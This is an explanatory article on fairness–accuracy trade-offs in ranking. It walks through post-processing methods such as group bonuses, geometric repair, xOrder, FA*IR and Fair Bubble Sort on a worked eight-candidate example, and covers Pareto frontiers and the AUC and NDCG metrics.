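# Pareto frontiers for fairness and accuracy in ranking: filtering dominated models from a post-processed family

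## Rankings, scores and the accuracy–fairness plane

A ranking system orders people or things so that its users can deal with the top of the list first. Employers rank applicants, lenders rank borrowers by risk, and search engines rank pages. In most of these systems, a model scores each item, and the scores determine the order. This order can be accurate, with the candidates who would do well mostly near the top, and still place members of one social group below members of another far more often than the reverse. Researchers in algorithmic fairness have developed many techniques for narrowing that gap, but these often reduce accuracy.

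One way to see the tradeoff between accuracy and fairness is to adjust a single finished model's output by many different amounts and measure the accuracy and unfairness of each resulting ranking. For some of these rankings, another ranking is at least as good on both measures and better on one, so on these two measures there is no reason to use them. Discarding them leaves a Pareto frontier, along which any gain in fairness lowers accuracy.

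### How scores become a ranking

A scoring rule is a function that gives each item a number, and sorting by that number produces the ranking. The survey *Fairness in Ranking* (Zehlike, Yang and Stoyanovich, 2022) gives the example of eight university applicants, each with a school grade and two results from the SAT, the American admissions test, all on a scale from 1 to 5. The admissions officer adds each applicant's three numbers, getting totals of 14, 12, 11, 10, 8, 7, 6 and 4, and interviews the top four in that order.

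Instead of writing the formula by hand, the officer can train a model on the records of former students to predict how well a student will do by graduation, then rank this year's applicants by the predictions. The ranking depends heavily on which outcome the model learns to predict. In the survey's example, a model that predicts success in the humanities puts the applicant with the highest simple sum in joint last place and the applicant who came sixth by that sum in first.

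*Scoring Is Not Enough* (Singh, Kash and Ohannessian, 2026) describes learning to score items and then sorting them by score as the main paradigm in search and recommendation. The same method is used for other tasks, such as deciding which sites an inspector should visit first or in what order to run medical tests.

Most fairness research has studied classification, or yes-or-no prediction. A bank that approves everyone above a cut-off, for example, can approve one applicant without affecting another. But in a ranking, someone can move up only if someone else moves down, so any adjustment that helps one group also lowers the positions of particular people, who may belong to either group.

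Hiring has become the most contested use. In May 2025 a federal court in San Francisco let a nationwide age-discrimination action go forward against Workday, which sells screening software to employers. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025) quotes the court's description of the policy at issue, the use of a recommendation system "to score, sort, rank, or screen applicants". In June 2026 the court ruled on Workday's motion to dismiss. Lawyers at Duane Morris point out that this was not a final ruling on the merits, so the claim that the software screens out applicants by race, age and disability remains an allegation.

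Lending has used scores for much longer. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), a consumer credit score is based on repayment history, debts relative to credit limits, the length of the credit history and the frequency of requests for new credit. The score represents the likelihood that a borrower will repay on time, and it affects whether the person gets a loan and on what terms.

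In search, the items are documents, and the score estimates how relevant each one is to a query. Fairness becomes a concern when the documents represent people, as job profiles do, or when their authors or publishers have a stake in who sees them.

### Protected groups and labels

A protected group is a set of people who share a sensitive attribute, such as sex, race or age, and belong to a minority or historically disadvantaged part of the population. A document's sensitive attribute usually describes whoever produced or published it, such as the gender of a paper's authors or the source of a news article.

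Four of the eight university applicants are women, but only one woman is in the top four. If the officer wants the interview list to match the pool, the change with the smallest possible loss in score is to swap the fourth person, a man with 10 points, for the fifth, a woman with 8. The combined score of the interviewees falls from 47 to 45. Arithmetic alone cannot settle whether this trade-off is acceptable, a difficulty that recurs throughout the subject.

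Most work on ranking trade-offs compares two groups at a time. Zehlike and colleagues note that a shortlist can contain the right share of women and the right share of Black candidates and still contain too few Black women. An analyst also can't assume which group a model disadvantages. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested fourteen language models on pairs of résumés with names that signal race or sex. In the race comparison, which used 24,024 paired job postings per model, only one model favoured White-coded names. GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model, favoured male candidates by 1.92 percentage points. Every model from 2024 or later with complete gender data either favoured women, by between 0.18 and 5.80 points, or showed no gap. An employer who applied a fixed correction based on the older pattern would have made several of the newer models less fair.

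An analyst judges a ranking's accuracy by comparing it with labels. An outcome label records what happened in a past case, and a relevance label records what a human judge thought of an item. In lending, the natural label is whether the borrower repaid. *Fairness vs Performance* (Wilms and Heitz, 2026) uses this case to point out that the bank has to decide before it knows whether the borrower will repay. In search, assessors grade documents by hand, and one widely used set from Yahoo has grades from 0 for a bad match to 4 for a perfect one.

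Hiring has no label of comparable quality. Researchers who collected the top forty profiles for 54 queries on a German job site had no record of who had turned out to be a good hire, so they built a score from education, experience and profile popularity. Lending labels are also incomplete, because a lender never learns whether the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

Labels can also carry the disparity that the analyst wants to measure. Some health datasets use the number of medical visits as the ranking target, so a sick person who cannot get to a doctor looks healthy. The survey describes two opposed assumptions about such data. The first, "what you see is what you get", is that the measured quantity is close to the real one and group differences in it are real. The second, "we are all equal", is that group differences come from biased measurement.

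Accuracy in this field always means agreement with the label, and nobody can tell from the data alone whether the label is sound or skewed against one group. Which one we assume changes how to read every accuracy figure that follows. A ranking that agrees less with a sound label is a worse ranking, but if the label is skewed, some of the measured loss of accuracy may not be a real loss.

### Data, training or finished scores

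Fairness techniques fall into three kinds according to when they act. Pre-processing changes the data before training, for example by reweighting or resampling records, so that the data contain less discrimination for the model to learn. According to *Learning to Rank with Top-K Fairness* (2025), an unbiased training set is complex to create, and trying to create one can lead to reverse discrimination.

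In-processing changes how a model is trained. The developer adds an unfairness penalty to the training loss, or trains a second model to guess each person's group from the first model's output and penalises the first model when the guess is correct. These methods are considered powerful because fairness shapes what the model learns. The review *Trade-offs Between Individual and Group Fairness in Machine Learning* (2026) also lists their drawbacks, mainly that they require heavy computation and depend closely on the type of model.

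Post-processing changes a trained model's scores, or the ranking they produce, without changing the model. Examples are the admissions officer's swap and adding a fixed bonus to the score of everyone in one group, then sorting again.

Post-processing is often the only option. Narla (2026) observes in *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* that the other two approaches need access to the training pipeline, which many organisations lack because a vendor retrains the model on its own schedule or an online service returns only predictions. An employer who rents a screening tool can still adjust the scores it returns.

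Post-processing also produces a whole family of rankings with little computation, and the rest of the method depends on this. To compare fifty levels of adjustment, a lender using a group bonus trains one model, stores its scores, and adjusts and sorts them fifty times, whereas an in-processing method would typically require training fifty models. Each level of adjustment gives another version of the same model.

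The best evidence that post-processed models perform well comes from classification. *Unprocessing Seven Years of Algorithmic Fairness* (Cruz and Hardt, 2023) trained 1,000 models on each of five prediction tasks built from US census survey data. The models came from twenty kinds of algorithm, with and without pre- or in-processing for fairness. For each task, the paper selected one model purely for its accuracy and gave each racial group its own acceptance threshold, loosening the permitted gap in error rates in steps of 0.01. The adjusted versions of that model matched or beat all 1,000 trained models at every level of disparity. One of the in-processing methods took about ten times as long to train as the plain model it started from.

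This result is strong but has limits. Cruz and Hardt used census-style tabular data, on which standard methods probably produce scores close to the best possible, and did not test images or text. They also studied yes-or-no decisions, and the result may hold less well for rankings, since Singh and colleagues prove that no rule that scores items one at a time and then sorts them can reach every available trade-off.

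Post-processing does not always reduce the gap between groups. Narla applied one standard tool, which sets separate thresholds for each group, to models in eight evaluations ranging from criminal justice to student performance. The tool reduced the gap in 9 of the 14 cases where it was originally large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where the model was nearly fair to begin with. Four cases is a small sample, and each of the five failures among the large gaps reversed under one of two checks on the measurement. Still, the pattern is a good reason to measure every version, including the unadjusted one, rather than assume that an adjustment will narrow the gap.

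Post-processing also faces two objections unrelated to performance. A group bonus requires the operator to know each person's group, and many operators do not collect that information. It also treats people differently by group when the decision is made, which may be unlawful in the United States. Zehlike and colleagues cite the Supreme Court case Ricci v. DeStefano as a warning about this.

### The plane and its frontier

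An analyst can compare several versions of a ranking by plotting each as a point, with accuracy on the horizontal axis and unfairness on the vertical axis. Versions further to the right agree better with the labels, and lower ones treat the groups more evenly, so the bottom right-hand corner is best. Usually no version reaches it. The unadjusted model tends to sit towards the right and fairly high, and stronger adjustments move the point down and to the left, though not always in an orderly line.

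Two analysts with the same fifty rankings can draw quite different planes if they put different measures of unfairness on the vertical axis. Wilms and Heitz note that most fairness criteria cannot hold at the same time, so choosing one is partly a philosophical matter.

If version B is as accurate as version A and fairer, B dominates A, and anyone who cares only about these two measures should drop A. If B is fairer but A is more accurate, neither dominates, and choosing between them requires a judgement about values. The Pareto frontier consists of the versions that no other version dominates.

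Writers on the subject use "Pareto frontier" for two different things. The achievable frontier is the limit of what any method could do on a given population. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* (2026) uses the term in this sense, covering every mathematically possible classifier. A family frontier contains only the models that no other member of the family dominates, such as the best trade-offs among fifty adjusted versions of one model. It can never beat the achievable frontier and may fall well short of it.

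Pareto optimality began as an idea about people's welfare. Ehrgott (2012), in *Vilfredo Pareto and Multi-objective Optimization*, traces it to a passage that Pareto, an Italian engineer turned economist, published in 1906. Pareto wrote that the members of a community enjoy "maximum ophelimity", meaning roughly satisfaction, when any small move away from their position must please some of them and displease others. The economist Ian Little wrote of a Pareto "optimum" in 1950, in a discussion of income distribution.

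Mathematicians took up the same idea from the study of production. In 1951 Tjalling Koopmans called a combination of goods efficient if no possible alternative offered at least as much of everything and more of something. Harold Kuhn and Albert Tucker applied his definition that year to problems with several functions to maximise at once. Neither work mentions Pareto, whose name, as far as Ehrgott could find, first appeared in optimisation journals in 1970. The terms "efficient", "nondominated" and "Pareto optimal" are all still in use and mean the same thing.

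Pareto compared the satisfaction of individuals, whereas the accuracy–fairness plane compares two summary measures of a ranking. Replacing a ranking with one that dominates it on the plane still moves some candidates down, because every ranking has the same number of places. If each candidate cares only about their own position, every possible ranking is optimal in Pareto's original sense, since nobody can rise without someone else falling. A ranking is therefore dominated only with respect to the two chosen measures, and a candidate who loses a place in the better ranking may reasonably ask why those measures were chosen.

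The analyst builds the family by adjusting one model's scores in many ways, then measures every member on the same labelled cases. Comparing the members and discarding the dominated ones is mechanical. Before anyone relies on the remaining rankings, the analyst should check whether any look undominated only by chance, since the sample is limited, and whether the whole family may lie far from the achievable frontier. Someone must then choose one of these rankings using criteria beyond the accuracy–fairness plane.

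## Building a family of fairness-adjusted rankings from one model

An analyst can build a family of rankings using only a trained model's stored scores and a record of each item's group. *Fair Classification with Efficient and Post-hoc Controllable Fairness-Accuracy Trade-off* uses the term "post-hoc controllability" for the ability to change the balance between fairness and accuracy after training, and gives the example of a company whose guidelines become stricter a few months after launch.

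Nearly all the methods below keep the order within each group, so they can change only how the groups' lists interleave.

In this example, there are eight candidates, four in group a and four in group b. A model has scored each of them between 0 and 1, and each has a label that is 1 if the candidate later did well and 0 if not.

| Group a | Score | Label | Group b | Score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
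| a1 | 0.90 | 1 | b1 | 0.62 | 1 |
| a2 | 0.80 | 1 | b2 | 0.50 | 0 |
| a3 | 0.65 | 0 | b3 | 0.45 | 0 |
| a4 | 0.60 | 1 | b4 | 0.30 | 0 |

The model ranks the group a candidate higher in 15 of the 16 pairs that contain one candidate from each group. Its only two mistakes about outcomes are ranking a3, who did badly, above b1 and a4, who did well. The eight candidates can be ranked in 40,320 orders, but only 70 of those keep the model's order within both groups.

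### A fixed bonus for one group

The simplest adjustment adds the same bonus to every score in group b and sorts again. It needs only the scores and the group labels. The analyst varies the size of the bonus, in this example trying 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.16, 0.19, 0.25, 0.29 and 0.32. The table shows the order at two of these values.

| Place | Bonus 0 | Bonus 0.29 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a1 (0.90) | b1 (0.91) |
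| 2 | a2 (0.80) | a1 (0.90) |
| 3 | a3 (0.65) | a2 (0.80) |
| 4 | b1 (0.62) | b2 (0.79) |
| 5 | a4 (0.60) | b3 (0.74) |
| 6 | b2 (0.50) | a3 (0.65) |
| 7 | b3 (0.45) | a4 (0.60) |
| 8 | b4 (0.30) | b4 (0.59) |

With a bonus of 0.29, each group leads in eight of the sixteen mixed pairs. The bonus nearly doubles b4's score, but b4 still ranks last, and a4, who did well, falls from fifth place to seventh.

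A member of group b overtakes a member of group a once the bonus exceeds the difference between their scores, so b1 passes a3 just above 0.03 and b2 passes a4 just above 0.10. This example has twelve distinct positive differences, so bonuses from zero upwards can produce only thirteen rankings, ignoring exact ties. The eight bonuses produce the first eight. Bonuses between the same two neighbouring differences, for example 0.21 and 0.27, give the same ranking. With a small data set, an analyst can list the score differences and try one bonus between each neighbouring pair. With thousands of items, the differences lie so close together that an evenly spaced grid loses little.

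A bonus of zero gives the unadjusted ranking. With a bonus above 0.60, every member of group b ranks above every member of group a, so the ranking is as lopsided as possible, now in group b's favor. The order within each group never changes because everyone in a group receives the same bonus.

Overshooting has happened in practice, when Paris gave bonus points to disadvantaged pupils applying to high schools. Policymakers set the number of points somewhat arbitrarily, and one school ended up with 83% low-income pupils when the goal was 40%. *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking* (Gale and Marian, 2023) describes this case and proposes computing the points from data instead. Its algorithm samples from the expected pool of applicants and looks for the bonuses that bring the make-up of the selected group closest to that of the whole pool, so a school can publish its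 bonuses before anyone applies.

Their formula also covers more than two groups. The adjusted score is the original score plus, for each protected attribute, the bonus multiplied by the attribute's value. A pupil who is both disabled and from a low-income family receives both bonuses. If the school records income disadvantage on a scale from 0 to 1, a pupil at 0.5 receives half the bonus. Gale and Marian allow only positive bonuses because, they argue, people would see a negative one as a penalty and might not accept it.

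An analyst can narrow the range of bonuses worth trying. *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (2019) shows, for university admissions, that the best bonus must fall in a narrow range that the score distributions determine in advance. *Towards Data-Driven Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty* (2020) applies a range of bonuses to forecasts of future applicants. For each bonus, it adds the fall in the average score of admitted students to a weight times the gap in admission rates. It keeps only the bonus with the lowest total, but an analyst building a family would keep the result for every bonus.

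### A curve for one group's scores

A bonus raises everyone in the group by the same amount. Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *The Fairness of Risk Scores Beyond Classification*, instead apply an increasing function to one group's scores, which can raise some parts of the scale more than others. This preserves the order within the group, and therefore the model's accuracy within it, and changes only comparisons between the groups.

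Their curve is the logistic function 1/(1 + exp(2 − αx)), where x is the old score and α, the setting, runs from 0 to 5. At α = 4, the group b scores from the example, 0.62, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.30, barely change, becoming 0.62, 0.50, 0.45 and 0.31. At α = 5 they become 0.75, 0.62, 0.56 and 0.38, which gives the same order as a bonus of 0.12. At α = 0 all four candidates tie at 0.12, which destroys the order within the group, so zero does not mean "no adjustment". The useful range starts near 4.

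A curve can also produce rankings that no bonus can. At α = 7, beyond the range Kallus and Zhou searched, the order is b1, a1, b2, a2, b3, a3, a4, b4. Because b2 trails a2 by 0.30 and b4 trails a4 by the same amount, any bonus that lifts b2 over a2 also lifts b4 over a4.

Kallus and Zhou used labelled data to find the α with the smallest cross-group gap. The gap is the difference between the chance that a positive from group a outranks a negative from group b and the chance that a positive from group b outranks a negative from group a. They tested the method on four data sets, covering reoffending (COMPAS), heart disease (Framingham), loan repayment (German credit) and income (Adult). Accuracy here is the AUC, the chance that a random positive outranks a random negative.

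| Data set | AUC before | AUC after | The two cross-group chances after |
|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.743 | 0.730 | 0.724 and 0.716 |
| Framingham | 0.771 | 0.772 | 0.761 and 0.758 |
| German credit | 0.798 | 0.779 | 0.753 and 0.760 |
| Adult | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.895 and 0.898 |

Overall AUC never changed by more than about 0.02. On the COMPAS data, the two chances were 0.604 and 0.813 before the adjustment, so the curve removed nearly all of a 0.21 gap and lowered AUC by 0.013. The German credit figures deserve less weight because that data set has only 1,000 people, and the standard errors of the AUC within each age group were 0.03 and 0.05, larger than the change in the table.

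The results also cover only the end point, where the gap is smallest. Kallus and Zhou note that restricting the parameter range limits the strength of the transformation, so an analyst could build a family of rankings by relaxing that limit in steps. They offered the adjustment mainly to show how much distortion equal treatment would require, and were not convinced that risk scores should be adjusted at all.

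They also analysed a curve that is computed directly from the data and has no α. It replaces each group b score with the group a score that has the same share of its own group's positives above it. The remaining cross-group gap equals the difference between the groups' own AUCs, so it is zero if the model ranks people equally well within each group.

### Part of the way to a common distribution

Geometric repair also matches positions, but it moves both groups' scores towards a distribution between them. A person's quantile is their relative position within their own group. In the example, a2 and b2 have the same quantile because each is second of four. Geometric repair averages the two groups' scores at each quantile, weighting by group size. The groups are equally large, so a2's 0.80 and b2's 0.50 average to 0.65.

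Each person's new score is (1 − λ) times the old score plus λ times the common score for their quantile, where the setting λ runs from 0 to 1.

| Quantile | Group a | Group b | Common score | Group a at λ = 0.5 | Group b at λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best | 0.90 | 0.62 | 0.76 | 0.830 | 0.690 |
| Second | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.65 | 0.725 | 0.575 |
| Third | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.600 | 0.500 |
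| Fourth | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.525 | 0.375 |

Mathematicians call the common distribution the Wasserstein barycentre. The Wasserstein distance between two sets of scores measures how far the scores must move to turn one set into the other, and the barycentre is the set closest to both groups. Any shared distribution would equalise the groups, even one that gave everybody a score of 0.5. Del Barrio, Gamboa and colleagues (2018) repair a model's input data rather than its scores. In *Obtaining fairness using optimal transport theory*, they explain that the shared distribution should resemble both originals as closely as possible, because every movement loses information that the prediction needs.

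At λ = 0 the scores are unchanged, and at λ = 1 both groups have the same score distribution, so the maximum adjustment does not overshoot as a large bonus does. Kwegyir-Aggrey, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *Repairing Regressors for Fair Binary Classification at Any Decision Threshold*, measure disparity as the difference between the shares of each group above a cut-off, averaged over all possible cut-offs. They prove that the disparity at strength λ is (1 − λ) times the original. In the example, it starts at 0.27, the mean of the four differences between paired scores, and halves to 0.135 at λ = 0.5.

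The ranking changes in jumps as λ rises from 0 towards 1, passing through only five orders of the eight candidates, the same five that bonuses of 0, 0.05, 0.12, 0.16 and 0.19 give. At λ = 1, a1 ties with b1, a2 with b2 and so on, and the result depends on the tie-breaking rule. Breaking every tie in favour of group a leaves it ahead in 10 of the 16 mixed pairs, while breaking them at random gives parity on average. The theory assumes smooth distributions in which such ties do not arise, so the tie-breaking rule matters mainly for small samples or models with few distinct scores.

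The method needs scores and groups but no labels, because quantiles do not depend on outcomes. An analyst needs labels only to tune λ for a measure that involves outcomes. On a census income task with race as the protected attribute, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues found that a λ of about 0.73 came closest to equalising true positive rates, and that full repair overcorrected. AUC fell from 0.834 to 0.816.

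They also prove that every value of λ gives a Pareto-optimal model, but they measure accuracy by closeness to the original model's scores, not by agreement with the labels. In the example, λ = 0.2 puts b1 above a3, which corrects one of the model's two mistakes and narrows the disparity. If accuracy means agreement with the labels, the unadjusted ranking at λ = 0 is therefore less accurate and less fair than the one at λ = 0.2, although it is Pareto-optimal under the theorem's definition.

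A related method varies the definition of fairness instead of the strength of the adjustment. *Beyond Incompatibility* (Zehlike, Loosley et al., 2022) starts from three criteria that an imperfect model cannot satisfy together when the groups' base rates differ: scores that match the real rate of positives in each group, equal average scores for both groups' negatives, and equal average scores for both groups' positives. Its algorithm, FAIM, builds a target distribution for each criterion and uses optimal transport, the mathematics behind the barycentre, to move between them according to three weights set by the decision maker. One of the tests used product rankings from the online retailer Zalando.

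### Merging two sorted lists

The methods so far compute new scores, which then determine how the groups are interleaved. The xOrder algorithm chooses the interleaving directly. Cui, Pan and colleagues (2020) show why this is useful in *Towards Model-Agnostic Post-Hoc Adjustment for Balancing Ranking Fairness and Algorithm Utility*, using a list of nine items whose cross-group gap is 0.75. Two different interleavings bring the gap to zero, but one has an AUC of 0.56 and the other 0.83.

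The algorithm takes the two groups' lists of labeled items, each sorted by score, and looks for the merged list that maximizes AUC minus λ times the cross-group gap, where λ is now any non-negative weight. Checking every merge is impossible for lists of realistic size, since the number of ways to merge two lists of 1,000 items has about 600 digits. The algorithm instead uses dynamic programming, which builds the answer from the answers to smaller problems.

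The algorithm merges the two groups' ranked lists using a grid. The cell in column i and row j holds the best merge it has found of the top i members of group a and the top j members of group b. The last item in that merge must be either the i-th member of a or the j-th member of b, so the algorithm compares only two candidates, each of which adds one item to the merge in a neighbouring cell, and keeps the better one. To score a candidate, it compares the members already placed with the whole of the other group, treating those not yet placed as if they ranked below. The last cell holds the complete ranking. For two lists of 1,000 items, the grid has about a million cells, which a computer fills quickly.

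The algorithm's guarantee depends on λ. At λ = 0 it provably finds the merge with the highest AUC, which need not be the original ranking. In the eight-candidate example the best merge is a1, a2, b1, a3, a4, b2, b3, b4, the same order that a bonus of 0.05 gives. One mistake remains, a3 above a4, which no merge can correct because merging keeps the order within each group. As λ grows without limit, the cross-group gap falls below a small bound. The 2020 paper sets this bound at one divided by the number of positives in whichever group has fewer. The extended version, *Bipartite Ranking Fairness through a Model Agnostic Ordering Adjustment* (Cui, Pan and colleagues, 2023), instead uses the positives of group a and the negatives of group b. With 200 of each, either bound is half a percentage point.

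For the weights in between, which matter most for a family, the algorithm guarantees only a local optimum because the objective contains the absolute size of the gap. A merge that favours group a early on can score worse than its rival in the same cell, so the algorithm discards it, even if later placements favouring group b would have cancelled the imbalance and made it the better merge. If the objective uses the signed gap, it penalises a disparity against one group and rewards a disparity against the other, so each placement adds a fixed amount whatever comes later. Cui and colleagues show that xOrder then finds the true optimum. However, a large weight on the signed gap pushes the ranking past equality and creates a disparity in the opposite direction.

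The example also shows how much the result depends on the fairness measure in the objective. The merge with the highest AUC already has no cross-group gap, because group a's three positives outrank all of group b's negatives and b1 outranks a's only negative, so changing λ involves no trade-off. Yet group a still ranks higher in 14 of the 16 mixed pairs. An analyst who cares about that imbalance can put it into the objective instead, as the 2023 version allows.

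A merged list ranks only the people in it, so the analyst needs a rule for scoring new applicants. Cui and colleagues keep group a's scores fixed and space group b's scores evenly between the neighbouring group a scores. If the learned order is a, b, b, a, and the two members of group a have scores of 0.8 and 0.5, the two members of group b receive 0.7 and 0.6. A new applicant from group b whose old score lies between two known old scores receives a new score by linear interpolation between the two corresponding new ones. For example, if old scores of 0.8 and 0.5 became 0.7 and 0.4, an applicant with 0.65 receives 0.55. In effect, xOrder has learned an increasing piecewise linear function for group b. The transfer assumes that new applicants' scores have the same distribution as the old ones.

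With three or more groups, the grid gains a dimension for each group and soon becomes too large. Cui and colleagues' shortcut is to merge two groups, treat the result as a single list, and merge the next group into it.

### Minimum shares at the top of the list

Some users care more about who appears on the first page of results than about pairwise comparisons. For them, the natural adjustment is to require a minimum number of protected candidates in the top k, for every k. *Fair Rank Aggregation* (2023) generalizes this to lower and upper limits for every group. For every k, each group must hold at least a set share of the top k places, rounded down, and at most another set share, rounded up. The task is to find the ranking closest to the original that meets these limits.

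Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues (2017), in *FA\*IR*, set the minimum number of protected candidates with a statistical test. The test compares the list with one filled by tossing a coin for each place, with probability p of choosing a protected candidate. A list fails if its top k places, for any k, contain so few protected candidates that the coin would produce that few or fewer at most 10% of the time. *FairSearch* (2019), which presents a software tool that includes the method, shows that when p = 0.5, the list needs at least one protected candidate in the top four, two in the top seven and three in the top nine. The first minimum applies at four places because the coin would choose no protected candidates in the top three 12.5% of the time, but none in the top four only 6.25% of the time.

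To build the list, the algorithm sorts the protected and unprotected candidates separately. At each place it takes the best remaining protected candidate if the list would otherwise fall below the minimum, and the best remaining candidate from either group if not. The order within each group doesn't change. The settings are p and the 10% tolerance, which the algorithm tightens because it tests the same list at many positions. Zehlike, Hajian and colleagues expect p to come from outside the data, from a law or a voluntary commitment. Their examples are the US government's 12% goal for federal workers with disabilities and Spain's 40% minimum for women among political candidates in larger districts.

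When p is close to zero, the minimum has no effect and the algorithm returns the original ranking, while at values close to one, protected candidates fill the top places until none are left. Between these extremes, the ranking can change in large steps. Without the correction for repeated testing, the unadjusted list of eight candidates passes at p = 0.5, even though group b holds only one of the top five places. At p = 0.7, the minimum becomes one group b candidate in the top two, two in the top four and three in the top six, and the algorithm returns the alternating list a1, b1, a2, b2, a3, b3, a4, b4.

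The best-known system of this kind in commercial use is DetConstSort, which Geyik, Ambler and Kenthapadi (2019) describe in *Fairness-Aware Ranking in Search & Recommendation Systems*. LinkedIn built it for recruiters searching for candidates. It uses no statistical test; each group's minimum among the top k is k times its target share, rounded down. When a group's minimum rises, the algorithm adds that group's highest-scoring remaining candidate to the end of the list. It then moves the candidate up past lower-scoring neighbours, as long as each neighbour stays high enough to satisfy its own group's minimum.

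With a target of one half for each group, DetConstSort also gives the alternating list. It cannot place a2, with a score of 0.80, above b1, with 0.62, because the top two must include someone from group b. FA\*IR needed p = 0.7 to produce the same list, so a share of 0.5 is a much stricter requirement in DetConstSort than in FA\*IR. An analyst who plots both families together should label the points by method and setting.

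*When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* (2021) quotes LinkedIn as saying that the number of searches with representative results nearly tripled, that its business metrics did not suffer, and that it extended the system to all Recruiter users worldwide.

### Swapping neighbours when the attribute is continuous

Age is continuous, so splitting applicants at 40 treats people aged 39 and 41 as different and people aged 41 and 64 as the same. In *Fair Bubble Sort*, Ferrara, Miyauchi and colleagues (2026) avoid the split by comparing pairs of people of different ages. They count the pairs in which the older person ranks higher and the pairs in which the younger person does. A ranking is fair if the two counts are equal, and its fairness score is one minus the ratio of their absolute difference to the number of pairs.

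The algorithm repeatedly swaps two adjacent people who are in the over-represented order, such as a younger person directly above an older one. It stops when the fairness score reaches the target ψ, which is the algorithm's setting.

Suppose a ranking lists five applicants aged 25, 30, 40, 35 and 50, from top to bottom. The older person ranks lower in nine of the ten pairs and higher in one, so the difference is 8 and the fairness score is 0.2. Swapping the first two applicants changes only their relative order, so the counts become eight and two and the difference falls by 2. A target score of 0.6 allows a difference of 4, so the algorithm needs two such swaps to reach it and four to reach full parity.

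The analyst can calculate the number of swaps in advance as half the difference between the starting imbalance and the permitted one, rounded up. A suitable pair of neighbours always exists while the imbalance remains, because if no younger person stood directly above an older one, the list would run from oldest to youngest and the imbalance would point the other way. No shorter route exists, because each adjacent swap changes the imbalance by at most 2, and reaching a ranking that reverses a given number of pairs takes at least that many adjacent swaps. Ferrara and colleagues conclude that no ranking that meets the target reverses fewer pairs from the original ranking.

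This leaves the choice of swaps open, and that choice affects agreement with the labels. When the algorithm uses membership of group a or b as the attribute, the eight candidates start with counts of 15 and 1, so parity takes seven swaps. One sequence of seven swaps gives the same list as a bonus of 0.29, in which positives outrank negatives in 13 of 16 cases. Another gives b1, b2, a1, a2, a3, a4, b3, b4, in which they do so in 12 of 16. The two lists are equally fair by this measure and equally far from the original ranking.

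A weighted version breaks such ties by always making the swap with the smallest difference in score. With two groups, this produces the same rankings in the same order as gradually increasing the fixed bonus, because the next pair the bonus reverses is always the neighbouring pair with the smallest remaining difference. The weighted version therefore adds something only when the attribute has more than two values, and there the guarantee is weaker. Ferrara and colleagues computed the exact optimum for 699,282 small cases, and in the worst of them the algorithm's result was 1.46 times the optimum. They conjecture that the ratio always stays below 2.

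Two people with the same attribute value, such as the same age, never swap places, so when the attribute is a group, the order within each group stays the same. The original ranking doesn't change at ψ = 0 or at any target it already meets, so a family can contain far fewer distinct rankings than settings. Ferrara and colleagues tried 21 targets, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.05, on four data sets. The German credit ranking began with a fairness score of 0.98, so only the last target changes it. The ranking for a data set about crime in US communities began at 0.56, so the last nine targets require swaps.

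### Ranking newcomers and knowing their group

A bonus, a curve and geometric repair each compute a new score from an applicant's old score and group, so an employer can score a new applicant without looking at anyone else. FA\*IR, DetConstSort and Fair Bubble Sort only reorder a given list. The employer has to run them again when an applicant is added, because the addition can change who has to move.

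| Adjustment | Setting | Labels needed to build it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed bonus | Size of the bonus | No | Scoring rule |
| Rising curve | Steepness α | Only to tune α | Scoring rule |
| Geometric repair | λ from 0 to 1 | No | Scoring rule |
| xOrder | Weight λ on the gap | Yes | Merged list, then a scoring rule by interpolation |
| FA\*IR and DetConstSort | Minimum shares | No | Reordered list |
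| Fair Bubble Sort | Fairness target ψ | No | Reordered list |

The difference affects applicants as well as operators. Gale and Marian argue that published bonus points let families work out a child's adjusted score, compare it with past cut-offs and judge the chances of admission. Families cannot do this with a reordered list, because a candidate's place depends on who else applied.

Every method here needs each person's group or age at ranking time, so errors in the records can change the results. With a bonus of 0.29, recording b1 as a member of group a drops b1 from first place to sixth, and recording a4 as a member of group b raises a4 from seventh to third. Operators without such records might try to guess the group from names or photographs. *When Fair Ranking Meets Uncertain Inference* tests DetConstSort in that situation, using error rates from real inference algorithms.

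## Measuring the accuracy and fairness of each ranking

Before comparing the members of a family, an analyst has to score each one for accuracy and unfairness. Researchers have proposed many formulas for both, and *A Post-Processing Approach to Fairness in Tie-Aware Rankings* (2026) notes that no clear criterion exists for choosing among the fairness measures. The choice can decide the result. For the eight candidates, one fairness measure improves steadily as the bonus rises from 0 to 0.29, while another is best at 0.05 and then worsens.

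### Agreement with the labels

To compute AUC from labels of 1 and 0, the analyst counts the positive–negative pairs in which the positive ranks higher:

AUC = correctly ordered positive–negative pairs ÷ all positive–negative pairs

A perfect ranking has an AUC of 1, and a random one has an AUC of 0.5 on average. The eight candidates are four positives and four negatives, which form sixteen positive-negative pairs. The unadjusted ranking orders fourteen of these pairs correctly, so its AUC is 0.875.

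AUC depends only on the order of the items. Each pair with a failure ranked above a success lowers it by the same amount, whether the pair is at the top or the bottom of the list. This suits a hospital that will work through its whole list, but a recruiter who reads only the first page needs a measure that gives the top more weight.

The standard one is NDCG, or normalised discounted cumulative gain. Place i has a weight of 1/log₂(i + 1), which is 1 for first place, 0.63 for second, 0.50 for third, 0.43 for fourth and 0.32 for eighth. The analyst multiplies each item's relevance by the weight of its place, adds up the products and divides by the largest total that any order could reach:

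NDCG = Σ relevance(i)/log₂(i + 1) ÷ the same sum for the best possible order

The unadjusted ranking has its positives in places 1, 2, 4 and 5, which gives it a DCG of 2.45 out of a possible 2.56, or an NDCG of 0.956.

The same change can lower AUC and raise NDCG. A bonus of 0.29 moves the successes to places 1, 2, 3 and 7. AUC falls to 0.8125 because a4 now ranks below two more failures, which outweighs the corrected mistake between b1 and a3. NDCG rises to 0.962 because moving a success from fourth place to third adds 0.069 to the total, while moving one from fifth to seventh subtracts only 0.054.

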